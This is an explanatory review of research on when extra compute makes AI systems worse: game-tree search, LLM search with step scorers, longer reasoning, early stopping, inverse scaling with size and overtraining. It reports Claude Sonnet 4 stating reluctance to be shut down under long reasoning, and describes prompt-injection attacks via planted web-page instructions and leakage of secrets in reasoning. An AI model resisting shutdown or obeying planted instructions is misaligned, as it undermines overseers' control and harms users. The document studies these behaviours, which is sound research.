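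Wilson and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 of Pearl's games with an evaluation function that was wrong 10% of the time. Of the three methods they compared, it was the only one that didn't get worse as the search went deeper. When they used the count of 1s as the evaluation function instead, the method still clearly beat minimax but did slightly worse than the product rule, an older method that treats evaluations as probabilities and multiplies them.

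These results depend on knowing the error rate, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent. But a real evaluation function that misjudges one position will probably misjudge the next one too. The method also can't use alpha-beta pruning, the standard trick for skipping branches that can't affect the result. It therefore searches less deeply than ordinary minimax in the same time, which would be a serious handicap in a game like chess.

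### Searching by simulation

AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, used Monte-Carlo tree search, which doesn't examine every move to a fixed depth. It runs many simulations. Each one follows promising moves down the tree to a new position, estimates that position's value, and adds the estimate to a running average for every position along the way. The most common version, UCT, chooses at each position the move with the highest value of

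Q + c√(ln n / nₐ)

where Q is the move's average value so far, n is the number of visits to the position, and nₐ is the number of visits to the move. A larger c makes the program spend more time on moves it has neglected. With unlimited simulations UCT finds the best move, but that guarantee is only asymptotic.

Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for such a decline in games they designed for the purpose. In each winning position, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each other move loses it with probability γ, called the critical rate. At γ = 1, every winning position has exactly one winning move, as in Nau's trees with m = 1.

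They proved that UCT can fail in these games even if it evaluates every position perfectly. With γ = 1 and two moves per position, the share of positions that are wins for Max is 100% right after the winning move and 0% right after the losing move. One level down, the shares are 100% and 50%, then 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%, so the gap halves at every level. UCT averages over the positions it visits, so if it explores evenly, a bigger tree makes the two moves look more alike.

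The proof guarantees even exploration by requiring c to be at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)) for a search of N positions. For 1,000 positions that is about 8,500, which is unreasonably high when values lie between 0 and 1. But in the experiments, accuracy also fell at much lower values of c. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran between 10 and 100,000 simulations per move. At γ = 1, UCT got worse with more simulations whatever the value of c, the number of moves per position or the evaluation function. At γ = 0.9, the decline was clearest with many moves per position and a high c. At γ = 0.5, it almost disappeared, and UCT showed little or no decline in Pearl's game.

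Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated a critical rate above 0.9 in 40 to 50% of the chess positions they sampled. The rate varies from one chess position to another, whereas it is constant in the artificial games, so these high rates don't make chess pathological for UCT. They leave open whether accuracy declines with more simulations in real applications, and advise users to plot accuracy against the number of simulations before deploying UCT widely.

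### Language models that search

A language model can also search by treating each step of its reasoning as a move. In beam search, the program keeps a few partial solutions, has the model propose several next steps for each, scores the results and keeps only the best. The number it keeps is the beam width. The scores often come from a process reward model, a model trained to judge individual steps.

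*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared such a step scorer with perplexity on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own text. With a beam of width k, the search scored k² candidates at each step, so width 4 meant 16. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model and scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
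|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, step scorer | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, step scorer | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B, step scorer | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B, perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |

The difference between the scorers is clearer than any single drop in score. Mistral's drop at width 3 is smaller than its standard error, and Llama's score at width 4 with perplexity has a standard error of 3.4 points.

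Dalal and colleagues estimate the largest useful number of candidates as 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²), where Δ is the true difference in quality between right and wrong steps and σ is the scorer's noise. The limit is about 8 candidates if Δ is twice σ, and about 91 if it is three times σ. The formula assumes that only one candidate is right, however many there are. If a fixed share were right, random noise would slow the gains without reversing them, as with a noisy proxy reward. A real fall in performance therefore probably requires a scorer that systematically favours some wrong steps, such as fluent ones.

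A step scorer doesn't guarantee improvement either. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) gave Llama2-7B an AlphaZero-style Monte Carlo tree search, with a learned model to estimate the value of partial solutions. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 56.0% with a small budget to 56.7% with a medium one, then fell to 53.6% with a large one, at 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per problem. On Game24, a number puzzle, it rose from 74.4% to 84.3%, then fell to 82.9%.

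The search had concentrated on a few steps that looked promising early, then picked the one it had visited most. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved the opposite failure, in which UCT explores too evenly, so a general rule to explore more, or to explore less, will not prevent both. Ugadiarov and colleagues replaced the selection rule with Sequential Halving, which divides the simulations equally among the candidates, drops the worse half, and repeats until one is left. Accuracy then rose at each of the three budgets, to 58.4% on GSM8K and 85.3% on Game24, though three budgets are too few to show that it keeps rising.

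Search relies on the scorer most early in a solution, where the scorer is least reliable. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found that step scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but at only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Across 23 sets of maths problems, no search method beat best-of-8, although the searches generated far more text. Once a beam search drops a good partial solution, it can't recover it. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found that at least 77% of failed searches had at least one workable partial solution at some step, then discarded all of them.

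One remedy is to let the program undo steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small scoring errors can add up over a long answer, and introduces a method, VGB, that sometimes erases a step and tries again. The paper proves that, for a broad class of scoring errors, VGB's accuracy doesn't deteriorate as answers get longer. The guarantee doesn't cover increases in the search budget.

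*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does address the budget. Its version of beam search ignores improbable next tokens, and the risk of losing the best answer shrinks towards zero as the search draws more samples per step. But the error of the reward model that makes the final choice remains. The proof also requires the best answer to be more probable than any rival at every length. A model that meets this condition would find the best answer without search, by always writing its most probable next token.

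Search is more reliable when a program can check the result exactly. *Reap* (2026) describes a system that searches for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. It solved 188 of 244 problems with up to 512 simulations per search, 194 with 2,048, the same 194 with 4,096, and 195 with 8,192. A misleading score can still waste simulations, but it can't make the system accept a false proof.

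## Reasoning for longer

A reasoning model can use more compute by writing more before it answers, without a search program or a separate scorer. Each step builds on earlier ones, and usually nothing outside the model checks it. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), length alone doesn't improve results. Extra reasoning helps when it explores different, relevant approaches and something reliable chooses between them. Otherwise it may only repeat or amplify a mistake.

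### Tasks designed to expose a decline

The question about an apple and an orange, on which Claude Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned at length, is one of many that Gema and colleagues used. Their tasks fall into four groups:

- trivial counting questions mixed with irrelevant maths or Python code;
- predictions of a student's grade from details such as hours of study, sleep and stress;
- logic-grid puzzles, in which the model works out from a list of clues who or what goes where;
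- questions about AI risk, such as whether the model minds being switched off.

The researchers wrote the counting questions themselves and adapted the rest from existing datasets. They built the main tasks to find conditions in which longer reasoning hurts performance, so the results are evidence that it can, but not much evidence of how often it does in ordinary use.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they included a keyword such as "think harder" and a maximum number of tokens in the prompt. For OpenAI's models, they instead set the reasoning level to low, medium or high. Models wrote more with larger budgets, though not in proportion. In the natural version, the prompt didn't mention a budget. The researchers sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by the length of their reasoning, and compared accuracy at each rank.

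Gema and colleagues describe five kinds of failure. Claude models were distracted by irrelevant details. Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to about 80% when the distraction was Python code. OpenAI's models coped better with distractions but tended to mistake an easy question for a famous problem that it resembled. One question mentions a room of n people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models tried to apply the solution to the birthday paradox. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, probably because these hid the resemblance.

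Longer reasoning also led models to rely on the wrong evidence. When the task was to predict students' grades, hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress. Showing it a few other students with their actual grades largely corrected this. In the longest attempts at the logic puzzles, models tried one hypothesis after another and second-guessed their own deductions. Opus 4's accuracy on these puzzles rose, fell and then recovered as the requested budget grew, so a test at only two budgets could have suggested either a rise or a fall, depending on which two were chosen.

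The fifth failure was a change in what a model wrote about its own survival. One question was whether the model is okay with its developers' decision to unplug it after building a better assistant. Across questions of this kind, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for the open model DeepSeek R1 it stayed at about 71 or 72%. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described being reluctant to stop existing, while questioning whether that reluctance was real.

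These survey answers are weak evidence about whether the model would resist a shutdown, and most results on the other safety tasks were flat or noisy. Still, a developer who tested Sonnet 4 only with reasoning turned off would have overestimated its stated acceptance of shutdown by 13 points.

### Ordinary benchmarks

*When More Thinking Hurts* reports smaller declines on benchmarks not designed to cause them. To control the length of reasoning, the researchers added "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop early, and made it answer once it reached its budget. The table gives the results for R1-32B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek R1, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

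| Reasoning budget (tokens) | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.4% | 48.2% | 52.5% | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.9% | 53.1% |
| Flip ratio | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 2.84 |

Accuracy rose by 14.2 points up to 10,000 tokens and then fell by 2.5. That drop is only about five questions, so it could be due to chance. Even if it is real, an operator loses more accuracy by stopping too early than too late. Stopping 6,000 tokens before the peak leaves accuracy 7.4 points lower, while stopping 6,000 tokens after it leaves accuracy only 2.5 points lower. The advice for training against a reward model is the reverse, because there a run that is too short does less harm than one that is too long.

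The flip ratio is the number of answers that change from right to wrong as the budget grows, divided by the number that change from wrong to right. When the ratio is above 1, the model loses more right answers than it gains, so its accuracy falls. The ratio doesn't show by how much. Two losses and one gain give a ratio of 2 and a net loss of one right answer, while 20 losses and 10 gains give the same ratio and a net loss of 10.

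The paper's flip counts for another test are hard to believe. On 60 problems from AIME, an American maths competition for school students, the paper lists 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right at budgets of 12,000 tokens and above. That would be a net loss of 55 right answers, but the reported accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about half a problem. The two figures can't both be correct as described. Accuracy is the more direct measure, and it gives much weaker evidence of harm than the flip ratio.

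The best token budget also depends heavily on the problem. On MATH-500, the easiest problems needed about 1,000 tokens and the hardest about 7,500. A single budget for all problems will make the model overthink some and stop too early on others.

### Effort settings on newer models

The models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, and the evidence on newer ones is thinner. Stet's *Opus 4.7 Low Vs Medium Vs High Vs Xhigh Vs Max* (2026) compared five effort settings on 29 real coding tasks from one software project. Medium effort did best, and the three higher settings cost more. But with only 29 tasks, one task changes the pass rate by 3.4 percentage points. DuelLab's *Claude Opus 4.7 is the first Claude with a V-shaped effort curve* reports nearly the opposite pattern on a benchmark of game-playing programs, where the middle settings did worst.

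Latitude's *Reasoning effort only matters without tests* discusses a claim on Reddit that Claude Opus 5's scores on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, drop when reasoning effort is set above `high`. The Reddit post also cites a code-review test in which the model's comments were more precise at a higher setting but caught fewer of the known problems. If that second-hand account is right, whether the model got worse depends on whether the reviewer cares more about false alarms or missed bugs.

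Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* recommends the second-highest setting for most coding work. It says the highest setting is useful for genuinely hard problems, and repeats the warning about overthinking in the company's developer guide.

According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, an effort setting affects how long the model reasons, how many files it reads, how much it verifies, and how far it goes before checking with the user. Raising the setting increases all of these at once, so a fall in quality could come from any of them. A developer who wants to know whether longer reasoning caused the fall has to vary the length of reasoning separately.

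The software around a model can affect its performance more than the effort setting does. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol played puzzle games at maximum effort. It scored about three times as high, with a sixth of the output tokens, when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed the history as it grew long. The model needed less reasoning for each move because it retained more of its earlier work.

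### Does length cause the errors?

A question that is difficult for a model may cause it both to reason for longer and to answer incorrectly. Longer answers would then be less accurate even if the extra reasoning didn't cause the errors.

This is a serious problem for the natural version of Gema and colleagues' experiment, which compares long and short answers the model produced under identical instructions. On counting questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. Accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, so confusion probably caused much of the drop.

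Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found a similar contrast by asking models the same question at least 30 times. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias. If its answers differ between attempts, part of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". When they split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half, incoherence was much higher in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same. When they gave the models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy rose, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So a long answer may be a sign that the model is struggling, even where a longer budget would help it.

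Confusion explains the falls less easily in the controlled version, where the researchers averaged all the answers at each requested budget. A confused attempt counted towards its assigned budget, however long it turned out to be. Opus 4 still did worse on the counting questions at larger budgets. However, the prompts differed in wording as well as in budget, so the wording could also have affected the results.

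A more direct test, which Caldarella and colleagues used, is to cut one reasoning trace at many points. The question and the reasoning before the cut stay the same, so a difference in accuracy must come from the text that follows. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* applied this test to six open models and 963 questions, with 16 reasoning traces per question. Each trace was cut roughly every 256 tokens, and 16 answers were sampled at each cut. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after accuracy had first reached its highest measured level, and the complete trace was 9.0 points less accurate than that best point. The loss was 17 points on GPQA but only 1.8 on MATH-500.

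Luck inflates these losses because the researchers used the same noisy measurements to choose the best point and to score it. If a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 20 cuts, and 16 answers are sampled per cut, the best cut will show about 73% accuracy on average. The complete trace will then appear to have lost 23 points, even though the model's chance of answering correctly never changed. The effect is strongest on questions where the model is undecided, which may be part of the reason GPQA shows a larger loss than the much easier MATH-500. The researchers' checks fit this explanation, since with only four answers per cut the average loss would have been 11.1 points instead of 9.0.

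Choosing one token cap per question, shared by all 16 traces, is less affected by chance because each accuracy is then an average over 256 answers. The best such caps would have raised accuracy from 72.3% to about 76%. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged. Reasoning helped overall, since the models scored only 36.3% when they had to answer without it.

Caldarella and colleagues report a larger gap for Qwen3, an open model, on the 2025 AIME problems. The model finished with the right answer on 58.3% of them but had reached it at some point on 91.7%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing accounts for little of that difference. The set has only 30 problems, but the result is good evidence that further reasoning can undo a correct solution.

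For questions with images, Caldarella and colleagues had another model classify 4,842 reasoning traces in which a right answer had turned wrong. Most of the errors were misreadings of the image or faulty logic, such as an answer that contradicted the model's own explanation, and few were arithmetic mistakes.

### Stopping at the right time

Stopping a model once its answer settles is meant to keep it from losing a right answer, but it can lower accuracy. In this method, a program asks for a trial answer after each step and ends the reasoning when the answer has stayed the same several times in a row. When Caldarella and colleagues required an unchanged answer for two steps on questions with images, the average length fell from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy also fell, from 66.5% to 63.2%. The share of questions on which the model found the right answer and then lost it rose from 10.1% to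 14.1%. A model can pass through the right answer and then repeat a wrong one twice, and stopping there prevents it from correcting itself.

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that stopping on agreement alone can work very badly. Their method, PUMA, asks for a trial answer only when a small model detects that a reasoning step adds nothing to the one before. It normally stops if the answer is the same at two such points and the reasoning model is more than 98% confident in it. The table compares several methods on Qwen3-30B by average accuracy on five maths and science benchmarks.

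| Method | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 81.7% | 0% |
| Prompt to skip reasoning | 68.8% | 45.3% |
| Prompt with an overall word limit | 54.3% | 55.5% |
| Stop when trial answers agree | 23.2% | 90.9% |
| Stop when the model is confident | 81.3% | 22.4% |
| PUMA | 82.5% | 28.2% |

Across five models, PUMA used 26.2% fewer tokens on average than full reasoning, without lowering accuracy. But generating trial answers also uses tokens. On one Nvidia model, the method based on confidence alone requested trial answers so often that it used 30.7% more tokens than full reasoning.

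PUMA is only slightly more accurate than full reasoning, so its main benefit is that it uses fewer tokens. It also gives a limited kind of monotonicity. If its stopping rule ends a trace at 4,000 tokens, any maximum budget above 4,000 gives the same answer, provided the model's reasoning doesn't depend on the maximum. Below 4,000, a right answer can still turn wrong as the budget rises, and the same can happen at any budget if the trace never triggers the rule.

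Developers can also train a model to reason for less time, for example by penalising length during reinforcement learning or by having it imitate shortened reasoning. This avoids generating trial answers, but developers have to repeat the training for every model. Caldarella and colleagues compared DualMind-VLM, trained to decide whether a question needs reasoning, with VL-Rethinker, trained to reflect more. DualMind-VLM used an average of 11.2 steps, compared with 23.4 for VL-Rethinker, with nearly the same accuracy (66.3% against 66.6%). It also lost a right answer on fewer questions (8.6% against 11.1%). This is a better balance of length and accuracy than early stopping achieved, but the two models differ in other ways, so length training may not explain the whole improvement.

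An external limit is the simplest remedy, and its value depends on how finely the operator can adjust it. The October 2026 study of termination methods calculated how well three kinds of limit could work if the operator knew the results in advance. Choosing the best stopping point for each trace would match the accuracy of full reasoning with 14.2% of the tokens. A separate cap for each question would need 35%, and a choice between full reasoning and none would need 71.4%. The researchers also adapted one published method of each kind, and all three performed worse than these calculated best cases.

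### Resistance to attack

More reasoning can make a model harder to manipulate. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini while varying the amount of reasoning and the attacker's effort. In one test, the model had to answer a question using a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to give a different reply. In many of the tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more, although the researchers had not trained it against these attacks.

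More reasoning didn't reliably help when the rules about harmful requests were ambiguous, because attackers could find wordings that didn't clearly break them. In some other tests, a little more reasoning made the attack more likely to succeed before further reasoning made it less likely, perhaps because a model needs some compute to follow the attacker's instructions at all. That early rise would breach a strict monotonicity rule even though the largest compute budgets were the safest. An attacker may also be able to get the model to reason less than the operator's budget allows.

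Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When they looked only at final answers, the results were similar to those of the original experiment. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time at the smallest budget and 75% at the largest. It also became better at keeping secrets contained in its instructions. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

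The trend reversed in the reasoning itself. As R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning budget grew, the share of planted instructions that left no trace in its reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20%. Its success at keeping secrets out of the reasoning fell by roughly 60 points.

A decline of this kind is almost unavoidable. A longer trace contains all of the shorter trace it extends, so it is at least as likely to include forbidden text. The chance rises even when no single step becomes riskier, just as total harm rises with the number of outputs. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing such text, the total chance is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

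Wu and colleagues note that the practical danger depends on what the attacker wants. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked, but a model that mentions a planted instruction and doesn't follow it may be working correctly. A safety requirement must therefore specify whether the reasoning counts as output. Hiding the reasoning from users helps but isn't a complete defence, because some models can use software tools while they reason, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct hidden reasoning with carefully chosen prompts.

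The benefit of more reasoning also depends on how robust the model already is. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra compute adds more resistance to models that are already fairly robust, and that training on attacked data increases this benefit. So even if robustness rises with compute in a well-defended model, it may not in a weaker one.

### Accidents and wrong goals

Whether a model's errors come from bias or variance affects what kind of harm to expect when it reasons or acts for a long time. Hägele and colleagues found that errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning and on coding tasks that took more actions. They expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

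Incoherence would be a poor measure for a monotonicity rule, because it can rise while a system gets better. If bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance from 0.20 to 0.15, total error halves, but incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. A rule against rising incoherence would forbid that improvement.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions, variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. An agent can't average over actions that can't be undone, so its random errors can build up over a long task.

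Their tasks had clear right answers and, in their view, no meaningful error in the training objective. They worry that when the objective is wrong, that flaw would account for most of the remaining error as models become more capable. Longer reasoning could then make such a model pursue the wrong goal more consistently, and neither averaging its answers nor checking that they agree would reveal the problem.

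## Larger models and longer pretraining

An operator who picks the wrong reasoning length can change it for the next question, but a developer who builds a larger model, or trains one on more text, may use months of computing before finding out that it has got worse at something. Most of that compute usually goes into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples of how they want it to behave.

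Larger models with more pretraining predict text better, and the improvement is regular enough to forecast. But people want models for other tasks too, and better prediction can make a model worse at some of them.

### A contest to find tasks that get worse

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest they ran to collect tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants had to submit at least 300 questions and show how scores changed with model size across OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then tried the questions on other models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. They also paid people to check the answers, because an answer key with "true" and "false" swapped could also make larger models look worse. For every winning task, the checkers agreed with at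 least 98% of the answers they sampled.

Of 99 entries, 11 won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, largely because the entries didn't show convincingly that the failures would matter in the real world. The organisers sorted the winning tasks by four likely causes.

| Likely cause | Winning tasks |
|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instructions | Resisting Correction (copy a sentence without fixing its typo); Memo Trap (give a famous quotation a different ending); Redefine (answer as if π were 462); Prompt Injection (copy a text without obeying a command inside it) |
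| The model imitates human mistakes | Modus Tollens (if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false) |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Pattern Match Suppression (break a repeating pattern); NeQA (answer questions with "not" added); Sig Figs (round to significant figures, not decimal places); Into the Unknown (pick the new fact that would help answer a question) |
| Correct examples in the prompt are misleading | Hindsight Neglect (judge a bet by its odds, not its result); Repetitive Algebra (solve an equation after a run of examples with the same answer and one with a different answer) |

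In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt contains ten example bets, each labeled with whether taking it was the right decision. In these examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The final question describes a player who takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. The expected result was 0.06 × 5 − 0.94 × 50, a loss of $46.70, so taking the bet was still a mistake.

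Small models were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. Once training compute reached about 10²² arithmetic operations, accuracy fell below chance. These models could pick up the pattern that winning bets got a "yes" in the examples, but couldn't identify that the correct answer depended on the odds. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4.

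The results for Modus Tollens are harder to interpret. Small models scored close to 100% and larger ones close to 0%, but the right answer to every question was "yes". A small model that usually answered "yes" would score well without using any logic.

### Falls that reverse, and rises that do too

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Performance fell and then rose as model size increased on six tasks, and rose throughout on Repetitive Algebra. It still fell on the other four: Redefine, Prompt Injection, Pattern Match Suppression and Into the Unknown. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn an easier, misleading task that the largest can ignore, but they call this speculative.

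The recoveries were often incomplete. On Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens, the largest PaLM did no better than the smallest. With only four model sizes, the evidence for an upturn on some tasks comes from a single model.

Adding one solved example to the prompt also changed the four remaining declines into U-shaped or flat trends. When the example included the reasoning, PaLM models of every size scored almost perfectly on Modus Tollens. The same models can therefore pass or fail a monotonicity rule depending on how the tester writes the prompt.

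Gema and colleagues tested three models released in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, on nine of the tasks. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. Longer reasoning mostly left accuracy unchanged or raised it. One exception was Memo Trap, where Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it.

Prompt Injection, a task Gema and colleagues didn't include, had already shown the opposite reversal in the contest. Models got better at it up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute because they were learning to copy text. Beyond that they got worse because they had also learned to follow instructions, including the planted ones. A developer who stopped testing at 10²¹ operations would have seen steady improvement on a security measure and missed the decline that followed.

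A trend over the tested range doesn't prove whether the next model will be better or worse, so the rule-writer should require a new test at each size that a developer wants to deploy. The rule-writer could also sensibly ignore dips at sizes that nobody will use, because customers care whether the new model is worse than the one it replaces.

More recent studies have found declines on ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 115 of 1,485 problems, or about 8%. Some of these results are probably due to chance, since any two models make scattered mistakes and the researchers were looking for such problems. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined four families of models that answer questions about images. On 13 kinds of question, including jigsaw puzzles and thermodynamics, a larger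 model did worse than a smaller one in at least three of the families. Chance is a weaker explanation for these declines because they occurred on the same kinds of question in several families.

### Pretraining for too long

A single model can also get worse at a task as pretraining continues. McKenzie and colleagues saw this on some contest tasks when they tested saved copies of Anthropic models from different points in training. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) argues that this may be a bigger problem than inverse scaling with size, because a model that has done well on a test may later do badly on it.

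In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a decline that appears only after fine-tuning. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. It performed roughly the same as the 1.5-trillion-token version. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining". The loss is only two or three percent, but a developer would have paid to train on 700 billion extra tokens and got a worse product.

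The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, but the test may have stopped too early. OLMo-1B began to decline at around 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter. OLMo-7B has about seven times as many parameters, so it had reached only about 430 tokens per parameter. If when a model begins to decline depends on this ratio, which these experiments don't establish, OLMo-7B would begin to decline at about 17.5 trillion tokens.

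Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its parameters. To test this, they pretrained much smaller models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The more pretraining a model had, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, and it too did more damage to models with more pretraining when the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was fixed.

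Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage as

increase in prediction error ≈ ½ × d² × κ

Here d is how far fine-tuning moves the parameters, and κ is the sharpness, a measure of how strongly the error curves upwards in that direction. Longer pretraining lowers the initial error but raises κ. With invented numbers, the two effects might combine like this:

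| Pretraining tokens | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error before fine-tuning | 2.50 | 2.42 | 2.38 |
| Error after fine-tuning | 2.54 | 2.50 | 2.54 |
| Error after fine-tuning that moves half as far | 2.51 | 2.44 | 2.42 |

Halving the distance cuts the damage to a quarter, and the upturn disappears from this range, but the model may learn less from fine-tuning. In a simplified mathematical model, Springer and colleagues proved that longer pretraining eventually does harm if the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks differ enough and nothing limits how far the parameters move. Penalizing that movement delays the harm, but the model then learns the new task less well.

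### Is it the tokens or the learning rate?

Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, so a later copy of a model has had both more training tokens and smaller updates. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute models' fragility to the falling rate. They found that in two models whose developers held the rate constant for most of pretraining and cut it only near the end, sharpness stayed level until the cut and then rose steeply. In one of these models, SmolLM3-3B, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

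Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence doesn't prove causation. Springer and colleagues pretrained small models on different numbers of tokens, always ending with a learning rate of zero. The models still became more sensitive with more pretraining, so the final learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

Lowering the learning rate during pretraining does seem to affect results after fine-tuning, though. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models without lowering the learning rate after the initial warm-up. Their model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.8 points below the best conventionally trained one before fine-tuning and 1.1 points above the best afterward. Their model with 1 billion parameters went from 1.7 points behind to 0.3 ahead. A developer who chose the model with the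 highest score before fine-tuning would have ended up with a lower score after it.

Watts and colleagues reduce sharpness directly. At each step, their method finds a small change to the parameters that increases the error, then updates the model to reduce the error at that changed point. They compared it with standard training on 60-million-parameter models. On three of five fine-tuning datasets, the standard models became more fragile once pretraining had gone far enough, while models trained with the new method kept improving up to the largest budget tested, 192 billion tokens.

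The method roughly doubles the compute for each step, but using it only for the last tenth of pretraining adds about 10% to the total. Watts and colleagues also applied it late in the training of a model with a billion parameters. The model then lost 31% less of its general ability when they fine-tuned it on maths problems, but the method didn't help when they used a dataset about music. They have not yet tested reinforcement learning.

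Developers can also change the fine-tuning. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that overtraining harmed OLMo-1B less when fine-tuning switched gradually to the new data or kept some of the old data in the mix.

### Size and resistance to attack

A larger model might at least be harder to attack. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), from the safety research organisation FAR AI, tested this on open models fine-tuned for tasks such as detecting spam. The attacks add ten tokens to the end of a text to make the model misclassify it, for example by labelling a spam email as genuine.

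Larger models tended to resist attacks better, but the effect was weak. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the attack's median success rate rose at two of the increases in model size. Random differences in training, such as starting the fine-tuning from a slightly earlier saved copy, could matter more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold. Howe and colleagues suspect that many solutions work equally well on normal text, and that size has little influence on whether training finds one that also resists attack.

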